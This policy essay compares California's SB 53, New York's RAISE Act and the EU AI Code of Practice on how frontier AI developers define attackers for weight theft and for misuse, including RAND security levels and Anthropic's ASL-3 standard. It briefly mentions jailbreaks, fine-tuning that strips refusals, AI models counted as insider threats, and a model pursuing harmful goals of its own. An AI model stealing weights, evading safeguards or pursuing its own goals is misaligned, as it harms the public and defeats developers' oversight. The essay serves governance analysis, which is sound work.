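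According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The California Governor's Office's press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) slightly overstates the requirement by saying that a framework describes how the company "has incorporated" national and international standards. The law only requires a company to describe how it approaches incorporating them, so a company could probably comply by explaining that it has adopted very few.

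Both laws contain a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but a finding creates no legal duty. New York's RAISE Act also leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a victim could still try to sue a careless developer for negligence. The courts, rather than the Act, would then set any minimum level of care.

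### The two texts side by side

| Matter | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten in S8828 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | The same tests, for models with a link to New York |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed behaviours | Same |
| Framework | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten |
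| Misuse safeguards | Mitigations based on capability assessments, with a review before deployment | Same |
| Weight security | Cybersecurity practices for "unreleased model weights" | Same |
| Following one's own framework | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| False statements | Unlawful unless reasonable and in good faith | Same |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
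| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Updating the rules | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature | A state office can recommend changes and make rules |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

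The difference in the framework's wording is small but useful. A company could tell California that it approaches weight security by limiting access and following industry practice. The same sentence would probably fall short in New York because it doesn't explain in detail who has access or which practices the company follows. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, presented this as an improvement on California's law. A company covered by both laws will probably write one framework for both states, so Californians may also benefit from New York's wording.

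It may help least with weight security. Developers have a good reason to redact details that would help a thief, and both laws allow this. A detailed account of weak security would also satisfy the wording.

### What the earlier bills required

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each replaced an earlier bill that went further. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act, S6953-B, in 2025. Both earlier bills mentioned unauthorised access and misuse in the same clause and named sophisticated actors.

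The SB 1047 clause is in section 22603(a)(1) of AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), another unofficial copy. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity protections against "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, able to combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. This definition would fit the state groups near the top of RAND's scale.

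The bill's definition of post-training modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", so a single clause covered stealing a model, misusing it and removing its refusals. Another provision required reasonable care to put safeguards on a model and its "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and weren't limited to copies under the developer's control. On a strict reading, a developer would have had to consider what its safeguards would do on a stolen copy.

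New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a model. The act's definition of the protocol required it to describe, among other things, reasonable cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" the models leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from a model committing crimes on its own.

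The New York clause was narrower than SB 1047's. It covered only models within the developer's control, and it didn't define a sophisticated actor. But the protocol also had to describe tests of whether somebody could misuse or modify the model in a way that raised the risk. Another provision covered harm by a third person, such as a thief who misused stolen weights. The harm would count as the developer's doing only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and a different design or different security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

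Both bills also set a loose minimum standard. Developers had to use appropriate safeguards and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 also required them to undergo yearly independent audits and to be able to shut a model down completely.

A forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called the clause about sophisticated actors the bill's "single biggest flaw" and argued that the bill's controls would cost American companies money and make them less productive while Chinese competitors operated without them. The objection is serious because, if RAND's judgement about internet-connected systems was right, a duty to keep out the most capable states would have been impossible to meet. But the text in AGORA's copy called for "reasonable" protections, so a company that had taken sensible precautions and still lost its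 weights to a spy agency would have had a defence.

### What lawmakers dropped, and why

In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reprinted at length, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be as dangerous. He also thought it applied stringent standards to basic uses of a large model, and he wanted a law based more firmly on evidence. He didn't single out the security clause, and he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

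Newsom then convened the expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, an approach they later summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The law still covers only the largest models, and the revenue test narrows its coverage in one respect, so it doesn't really address Newsom's first objection. The biggest change was in the burden on the companies it covers.

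The legislature narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and explain how they judged the effectiveness of their mitigations. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons. That version also counted helping with a cyberattack as a dangerous capability and required developers to report any theft of weights, even if nobody was hurt. The committee also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030.

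By September, lawmakers had removed all of this. They had also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". One change broadened the bill instead, lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries from 100 to 50. The July version already listed weight security separately from mitigations, so the late amendments didn't cause that separation.

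In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom presented the law as a balance between innovation and public safety, and as a blueprint in the absence of federal rules. He asked the legislature to align the law with federal standards if the federal government adopted any that were at least as protective.

New York's bill changed more suddenly. The state's governor can propose changes to a bill the legislature has already passed and, if legislators agree, sign it on that basis. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cited two unnamed sources who said Governor Hochul wanted to replace the whole text with California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account and added that President Trump was then planning an executive order against state AI laws. The American Prospect pointed out that the binding "protocol" had become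 a "framework" describing a general approach, and that the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk had been removed.

Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, had wanted a stronger law than California's, according to City & State (2025). The final deal used California's law as its base, with what City & State called "just a handful of changes to strengthen it". Those changes did not bring back the clause joining unauthorised access and misuse, and S8828 doesn't mention sophisticated actors.

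Hochul publicly justified the changes by saying that the law would create "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, in a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed this on behalf of the city's technology industry, because companies would face fewer conflicting rules. But lobbying also played a part. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported that AI companies' lobbyists had lobbied Hochul while the release ban was still in the bill. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to both industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. It is hard to tell how much each reason influenced Hochul, since matching California's law gave the industry most of what it wanted.

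### Disclosure rules or minimum standards

In a letter supporting SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that without a law they might face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A law that binds all of them removes some of that pressure.

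Another argument for disclosure is that it lets the state collect evidence before deciding which protections to require. Nobody knows exactly which protections are sufficient, and lawmakers who fix them too early may choose badly. The expert group drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers know the most about their own models, and policymakers can't make good rules if developers keep that knowledge to themselves.

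Some business groups objected even to disclosure. They told the committee that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain reports on internal risks, and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive.

Supporters of minimum standards reply that publishing a plan doesn't make it a good one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favoured the first RAISE text because it required reasonable safeguards and cybersecurity and gave the state recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. The group also wanted federal agencies to develop standards based on companies' best existing commitments, and to hold developers to those standards. That would partly address the concern about fixing rules too early, because an agency can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature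 can amend a law.

The earlier bills were prescriptive only in parts. SB 1047 specifically required audits and a shutdown capability, but its security clause called only for reasonable protections and didn't name any technical controls. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) described SB 53 (the "TFAIA" of the title) as more prescriptive than the first RAISE text. That is fair with respect to paperwork, since SB 53 lists more topics and documents. The main weakness of a "reasonable" standard is its vagueness, because a developer might not learn what it required until a court decided, perhaps after a disaster.

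Disclosure also works better for misuse safeguards than for weight security. Outside researchers can try to jailbreak a hosted model and publish what they find, which gives the public some check on a developer's claims. They can't try to steal the model's weights without the developer's permission, and the developer may redact the details they would need to judge its security. A minimum standard would therefore help most with weight security, if the state could hire people able to tell whether a developer had met it.

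## Must a developer assume the same attackers for weight theft and for misuse?

None of the three texts requires a developer to assume the same attackers for weight theft as for misuse, although parts of the EU Code suggest this. A minimum standard for weight security has to specify which attackers a developer must keep out, because no defence stops everybody. The EU Code specifies them at least in part, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't.

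### Who might steal the weights

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each developer to set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The developer must consider its models' current and expected capabilities when setting the goal, so a goal that was adequate for one model may be too low for the next.

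The European Commission defines non-state external threats as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This is almost exactly the outside attacker in RAND's SL3, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. "Roughly comparable" could also cover a smaller group whose AI agents do the work of ten people.

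The definition of insider threats is based on access to sensitive resources and specifies no headcount or budget. Its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers AI models, as well as accidental leaks, which involve no attacker.

In RAND's SL3, the insider has far fewer resources than the ten professional hackers, but the Code sets no limit on an insider's resources. Under the Code, an executive who can overrule the security team counts as an insider threat, and would be much harder to stop than a group of hackers. The Code's controls against insiders, such as background checks and training, would probably do little to stop such an executive.

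### How RAND's levels dropped out of the Code

The Code's drafters published their third draft on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Commitment II.7 of the draft required developers to thwart "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders, and to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It also required them to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5, on terms left to the detailed measures. The attackers at SL4 and SL5 are state-level groups, so the draft's reference to those levels brought in states that its own description of the attackers left out.

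In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act*, Bryson (2025) asked why the commitment covered only non-state attackers. She also asked the drafters to delete AI systems from the list of insiders, because she objects to wording that treats an AI system as a responsible actor. The final Code kept AI models among the insiders and added "other expected threat actors", which could include states. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, so her comment may not have prompted the addition.

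The final Code still mentions RAND's report, but only as an example of guidance that a developer can compare itself with in its Model Report. The minimum attacker stayed nearly the same. One advantage of writing the definition into the Code is that RAND can't change a European obligation by revising its report. The disadvantage is that the developer of a very dangerous model now decides for itself which further attackers to expect, whereas the draft would have given it a named level beyond SL3 to aim for. The draft commitment also covered theft of algorithmic insights, training data and training code, which Commitment 6 doesn't mention.

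The two versions of METR's template Framework reflect the change. The summary in the older version, which was based on the Code's third draft, called for "at least RAND SL3" and for more security as models posed greater risks. The summary in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which follows the final Code, calls only for robust security measures designed to protect against threat actors. METR still included SL3 in several sample risk tiers, but as its own suggestion.

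### Does the Security Goal have to cover states?

Since insiders and the ten-person team are already covered, the phrase "other expected threat actors" can refer to little except states and non-state groups with more people or money. The phrase follows the word "including", so it is part of the minimum. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its weights must therefore include that state in its Security Goal. Signatories also accept that they should read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A Security Goal that ignored the most capable thieves would serve that purpose poorly.

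The minimum already includes some state attackers, because the definition of insider threats, unlike that of external threats, is not limited to non-state actors. An engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service is still an insider with access.

The first argument against covering states is that the drafters removed SL4 and SL5 from the text, so they knew how to require protection against states and chose not to. They also left each developer to judge which attackers it expects. Most importantly, a developer that admits it expects a state attack must commit to stopping one, and RAND's experts couldn't agree whether anyone can. A developer that claims not to expect one avoids that commitment, which is a poor incentive because it favours companies that think least about who wants their weights.

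The Code is probably best read as requiring a developer to include states among the attackers in its Security Goal when it has good reason to expect attacks from them. The developers of the most capable models would find it hard to deny that they have such reason. But the Code doesn't specify which kinds of state operation they must plan for. A developer could include standard state operations (RAND's SL4) and openly exclude a state's top-priority ones (SL5), which would give the AI Office a definite position to accept or reject.

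### Who might misuse the model

The Code's Security Goal has no equivalent for misuse. Measure 5.1 lists fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of "adversarial pressure", but these are methods of attack, and the Code doesn't specify who is using them. A student and a well-funded team can both try to jailbreak a model, but the team can keep trying for months and hire specialists.

The Code also describes misusers indirectly in a few other passages. For weapons and cyberattacks, its list of specified risks covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which mostly helps people who couldn't have managed an attack alone, and increasing the harm they can do, which mostly matters for people who could. Its list of risk sources also includes the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model. A developer therefore has to consider who might misuse its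 model, but it doesn't have to write down which of those people its safeguards must stop.

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to naming an attacker. It covers elicitation, which may involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or fine-tuning. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to their risk scenario. If the scenario involves trained biologists with a good programmer, testers can't conclude that the model is of little help just by typing questions into a chat window, because the programmer would have connected it to scientific software and let it make many attempts.

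Such choices greatly affect test results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper from Tsinghua University, points out that whether testers should count a success within 5 attempts or within 100 depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang also describes a trial in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. That result is worrying, but a developer can't infer from it how much the same models would help a team of experts.

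Elicitation measures how dangerous a model is, while Appendix 3.3 covers how well its safeguards work. The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The appendix again uses the phrase "adversarial pressure" without specifying the adversary.

Appendix 3.2 may fill this gap. It applies to the developer's "model evaluations", and the tests of safeguards under Appendix 3.3 are model evaluations too. On that reading, the people who test a filter must be as good at getting answers out of the model as the misusers in the scenario. This seems right, since a test by weaker attackers would prove little, but the requirement covers only the misusers the developer chose to describe.

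Appendix 3.3 also leaves out security. A developer checks its weight security under Appendix 4.5, against the attackers in its Security Goal. It can therefore run two testing programmes against two sets of attackers, and the Code does not require it to compare them.

### What the state laws mean by "internal or external parties"

Large developers in California and New York must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The wording is identical in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. The phrase covers everyone from a teenager to a spy agency without specifying a level of skill, so its only practical effect is that developers can't leave insiders out of their frameworks.

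The state laws describe misusers even less. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which describes the help rather than the person who receives it. One of California's legislative findings mentions "malicious uses", including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's version mentions only that AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, though the difference has no legal force. Both states' earlier bills had named sophisticated actors.

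New York's stricter wording might help a little, because a company would struggle to explain "in detail" how it keeps outsiders away from its weights without giving some idea of which outsiders it means. The state office could insist on that information.

### Is consistency implied?

None of the three texts explicitly requires a developer to assume the same attackers for weight theft and misuse, but a lawyer could argue that the EU Code implies it. Commitments 5 and 6 both aim to keep systemic risks "acceptable", and a single decision under Commitment 4 covers both. A developer can't judge the risk of a biological attack from its filters alone, because that risk includes attacks planned with a stolen copy of the model. Its Framework must also describe the misuse safeguards and security measures that the developer would need at each capability tier.

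The glossary supports this argument. In risk assessment, it generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards or none. Developers keep such versions for testing, and a thief who took one wouldn't have to remove its refusals. The glossary also defines "use" of a model as use by the developer "or other actors", with no exception for people who stole it. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective, and they ought to include theft, since their filters don't work on a stolen copy. The Model Report's comparison between the risk with mitigations and the risk from the fully elicited model also supports the argument.

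A similar but weaker argument applies to the state laws, because their definition of catastrophic risk covers "storage". A framework that covered jailbreaks and ignored badly stored weights would leave part of that risk unmanaged.

These arguments show that a developer has to count theft as a route to misuse, but not that it has to assume the same attackers for both. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the probability and severity of the harm. A developer might reasonably believe that a terrorist group would try to jailbreak its hosted model but never try to break into its data centre. It could then defend the weights against a different group, and its overall judgement would still be consistent.

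The developer also controls most of what goes into that judgement, including the acceptance criteria and the risk scenarios. If none of its scenarios includes a thief, Appendix 3.2 doesn't require its testers to match one. If it estimates the risk in words rather than numbers, a reader can't tell what chance of theft it assumed. The broad definition of "model" applies only "as the context requires", so a developer could argue that the definition covers the versions it made but not a copy that a thief has altered.

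The drafters' wording is the best evidence that the Code does not implicitly require developers to assume the same attackers for weight theft and for misuse. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to "match" the abilities of misuse actors. The drafters could have required the Security Goal to match the same actors, but they tied it to the model's capabilities instead.

In one sample tier of METR's template, weight security and misuse safeguards both depend on the model's capability, but the attackers are quite different. The tier is for a model that could significantly help non-experts obtain chemical or biological weapons able to kill more than 100 people. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that meets SL3. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants the advanced chemical and biological functions, monitor use, and confirm that thousands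 of hours of testing can't find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. The misuser is a non-expert, while the thief is a team of ten professionals or an insider.

The template's tier for cyberattacks also requires SL3, but only a "best effort" at refusals and filters. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or measures, and that the measures might not be sufficient. A developer could copy the template, strengthen either weight security or misuse safeguards while weakening the other, and still have a Framework with the right headings.

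### A worked case

Suppose a developer has a model that could help experts design a new pathogen (all numbers here are invented). The developer's misuse scenario involves a group of trained biologists with €5 million and two years to spend. The developer hires testers of similar skill and concludes that the biologists would have a 2% chance of getting this help from the hosted model. Its Security Goal covers insiders and ten hackers with €1 million, and its security team estimates that the hackers would have a 3% chance of stealing the weights.

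The developer puts these figures into the formula from the first section, which combines the chance of theft with the chance of getting past the safeguards:

0.03 + (1 − 0.03) × 0.02 = 0.049.

It reports a risk of just under 5%. But the two percentages describe different people. The 3% is the chance of theft for a group with €1 million, and the biologists have five times as much. They could spend €2 million on hackers, or on bribing a system administrator, and still have €3 million for computers and a laboratory. If this raised their chance of theft to 20%, their overall chance of success would be

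0.20 + (1 − 0.20) × 0.02 = 0.216,

which is more than four times the figure that the developer reported. As in the first section's example, better filters would hardly help. If the developer improved its security until the group had a 3% chance of theft, the total would fall to the 5% that it had claimed all along.

The developer might fairly reply that biologists with money don't necessarily know any competent hackers, and that hiring some would reveal the plot to people who might go to the police. If the evidence supported this and the group's chance of theft was 5%, the total would be about 7%, and the mismatch would matter much less. But the developer would still need to make that argument, because it can't reuse a figure it calculated for other attackers.

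Conversely, if the developer secured its weights against the €5 million group but tested its safeguards only against a €1 million group, the richer group would probably try a jailbreak instead of stealing the weights. A jailbreak could still do harm, but the developer can often fix it and ban the accounts behind it, whereas it can't get a stolen copy of the weights back.

The table shows what each text would make this developer do.

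| | Weight theft | Misuse | The gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Cover insiders, the €1 million group and any other attackers it expects | Match the biologists' elicitation abilities in its tests, and have sufficiently robust safeguards | Make one decision that counts both risks, and justify it to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Describe how it approaches securing the weights against internal or external parties | Describe how it approaches mitigations | Nothing specific |
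| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Describe in detail how it handles the same | Describe in detail how it handles mitigations | Nothing specific |

The Code requires the Security Goal to include the attackers the developer expects, and this developer has written a scenario in which a €5 million group attacks. The AI Office could therefore ask why, if the developer expects that group to try to misuse the model, it doesn't expect the group to try to steal it. The developer could answer that the group would probably try misuse and not theft, but it would have to give reasons. The Model Report must contain both the Security Goal and the results of the risk modelling, so the AI Office could compare the attackers in each, if the developer had described them clearly enough.

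Under the state laws, the developer could leave both budgets out of its framework. If it published them, it would have to keep both commitments, but it could do so without making the budgets equal.

### Should the law require matching attackers?

The worked case is the main argument for a rule requiring developers to assume the same attackers for theft and misuse. A developer that assumes one attacker for theft and another for misuse can add up two honest estimates and get a misleading total. A rule would also make developers specify the attackers they assume, which many do vaguely or not at all.

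Naming the attackers before testing is useful in itself, because otherwise a developer could run its tests first and then describe the attacker as having about the level of skill that failed. Zhang compares this to clinical trials, in which researchers write down how they will analyse the data before they see any. Zhang also compares it to ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. A study that Zhang cites found that six agencies' ratings differed widely, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different attributes. A regulator comparing two developers' private descriptions of a "well-resourced" attacker would have the same trouble.

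One argument against requiring developers to assume the same attackers for both is that thieves and misusers are usually different people. Google DeepMind holds in its safety framework, which Zhang quotes, that the people who would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's third class of attacker. A novice needs the model's help far more than a government laboratory does and is far less able to break into a data centre. If the law required the same attackers for both, a developer might have to prove that its filters hold against experts who hardly need the model.

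DeepMind is probably right about who would steal the weights. But the attackers who matter for weight security include anyone who might steal the weights and share them with novices. The argument therefore supports planning for a thief who is stronger than the misuser, but not for a weaker one, which is the mistake in the worked case.

A shared definition of attackers would be hard to write because attackers can't be ranked on a single scale. Zhang describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The Code's definition of non-state external threats covers all of these except knowledge of a field such as biology, which a bioterrorist needs but a thief doesn't. Ten excellent hackers might not know how to use instructions for making a pathogen. To require "the same attackers", lawmakers would have to describe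 people with both kinds of skill, who may be rare.

A strict rule requiring the same attackers for theft and misuse could also make things worse, because the easiest way to comply would be to drop the most capable attackers from both lists. A developer that considered misuse by governments would otherwise have to secure its weights to SL5, which nobody has reached. One that defended its weights against an intelligence agency might have to show that its filters could withstand one too.

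A one-way rule would avoid most of these problems. The developer would name the attackers whose misuse it claims to prevent, then show that they are unlikely to obtain the weights, whether by stealing them or by downloading a stolen copy. It could also plan for stronger thieves, and often should, because a theft can't be undone. But it wouldn't have to prove that its filters stop a state unless it claimed they do. In the worked case, the developer would have to raise its Security Goal to cover the €5 million group, or explain with evidence why that group couldn't get the weights.

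A developer could get around this rule by claiming less, for instance only that its safeguards stop novices. Under the EU Code, the developer would still have to justify to the AI Office why the risk from everyone else was acceptable, which would be difficult if the model could help experts design a pathogen.

The EU could introduce such a rule without rewriting the Code, since signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance. The chairs who drafted the chapter also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in 2027. New York's state office can make rules, but it isn't clear that it could require a comparison that the RAISE Act doesn't mention. California would probably need a new law. A one-way rule would also be weaker in both states, because a developer there that claimed less wouldn't have to convince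 anyone that the remaining risk was acceptable.

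## Which attackers do developers say they guard against?

The three sets of rules let developers decide which attackers to plan for, so those choices are mostly found in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Most of these policies describe attackers in only a few words. Anthropic's has been unusually specific about which thieves it does not guard against and why, and it has changed a great deal since 2025.

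### The attackers named for misuse

Zhang collected every description in the 12 companies' policies of who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table summarizes the results for five large developers, using the policy versions in force on 21 April 2026.

| Developer and policy | Date | Attackers named for CBRN misuse | Attackers named for cyber misuse |
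|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 and Frontier Compliance Framework | April and March 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, small teams, moderately resourced teams backed by experts, well-resourced attackers | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0 | April 2026 | People of low, moderate and high skill, and groups with extensive resources | None, only a comparison with what human expert teams can do in a month or more |
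| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2.0 | April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, experts, non-state actors, terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025 | Apparently none | Apparently none |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any attackers either. Magic, an AI company, gives the most exact description. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power to break critical infrastructure. A tester could use those figures to estimate roughly how many attempts the attacker could afford, but would have to guess if given only a label such as "high-skilled".

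Some of the companies with loose labels also promise realistic tests. Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI tries to approximate the best results likely attackers could get from a model. Zhang objects that a test can only be realistic relative to a particular attacker, so nobody can check the promise if the policy doesn't describe one. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to a company's claims about its security.

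Zhang's survey covers misuse but not theft, so it doesn't show whom each company expects to steal its weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from the same 12 companies, lists weight security and safeguards on deployed models as separate elements, alongside the capability thresholds that trigger new protections. A company can therefore strengthen both protections at the same threshold and still have different attackers in mind for each. Google DeepMind says it expects different attackers because, as the previous section explained, the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights.

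### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to group protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, gave each level a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, which only required security that could thwart most opportunistic attackers.

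Anthropic first applied ASL-3 that same month, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the whole standard as a way to prevent misuse, partly by making the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and partly by protecting the weights from theft. Anthropic therefore accepted that theft is a route to misuse, which none of the three sets of rules states outright.

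The most important threshold for ASL-3 was CBRN-3. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. Both halves of ASL-3 then applied. Anthropic later described this as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model became capable enough, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, such as those against misuse and theft.

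A model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Instead, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic set no threshold for help with sophisticated cyberattacks. It promised only to keep studying that capability, because it wasn't yet clear which protections would be needed.

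#### Who had to be stopped

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to show, by hiring people to attack the model, that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. One lucky success therefore wouldn't show that the standard had failed. Help counted as dangerous only if it greatly increased an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The standard didn't list who the attackers might be. Anthropic also had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they made little difference.

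According to a footnote, these tests might be impossible to pass if the weights were public, since fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. The same is true of stolen weights. When Anthropic measured how dangerous a model was, it did assume that the weights might be stolen, so it tested versions without refusal training.

The ASL-3 Security Standard was much more specific about attackers. It covered:

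- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- Anthropic's own employees, with large exceptions;
- state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about.

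In another footnote, the standard excluded the insiders best placed to steal the weights. It covered "basic" insiders, meaning those with no access to the systems that process the weights. It did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who, whatever their skill, had standing access to those systems or could request temporary access. It also excluded anyone compromised by a foreign state.

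Until version 2.2, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording took effect in the same month that the company first had to meet the standard. That timing looks bad, but it is also when a company would be most likely to review its definitions carefully.

Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website a set of non-binding plans from October 2024 for its ASL-3 protections. They included removing standing high-privilege access to the weights, requiring another employee to approve each temporary grant, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. These controls would make theft harder for the insiders whom the standard excluded, though Anthropic didn't promise that they would be enough.

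#### ASL-3 is not SL3

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, and both aim mainly at attackers less capable than a determined state. But SL3 also calls for protection against insiders who use their own access, and ASL-3 excluded most of them. A regulator who mistook ASL-3 for SL3 would overestimate what Anthropic had promised.

The gap also matters under the EU Code, whose minimum Security Goal covers insiders such as senior researchers and disgruntled employees. Version 2.2 of the RSP came out two months before the final Code, so it couldn't have followed the final wording. Anthropic later signed the Code, so the company's Security Goal has to include insiders with access to the weights, even those the RSP excludes.

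### Reasons for leaving out the strongest thieves

Anthropic said it excluded targeted state attacks and the ten or so strongest non-state groups because, before relying on ASL-3, it had to test whether the model would meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. If it wouldn't, stealing the weights would make them no more dangerous.

This reasoning holds for the thief's own use of the weights, but not if the thief shares them. It therefore applies better to intelligence services, which would probably keep their copies to themselves, than to criminal groups, which might sell theirs to people with basic technical backgrounds, the group CBRN-3 was about.

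Version 2.2's exclusion of state attackers also depended on testing that should confirm that a model couldn't help state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. In February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" do so. This doesn't show that the model could help them, but extensive testing hadn't settled the company's doubts.

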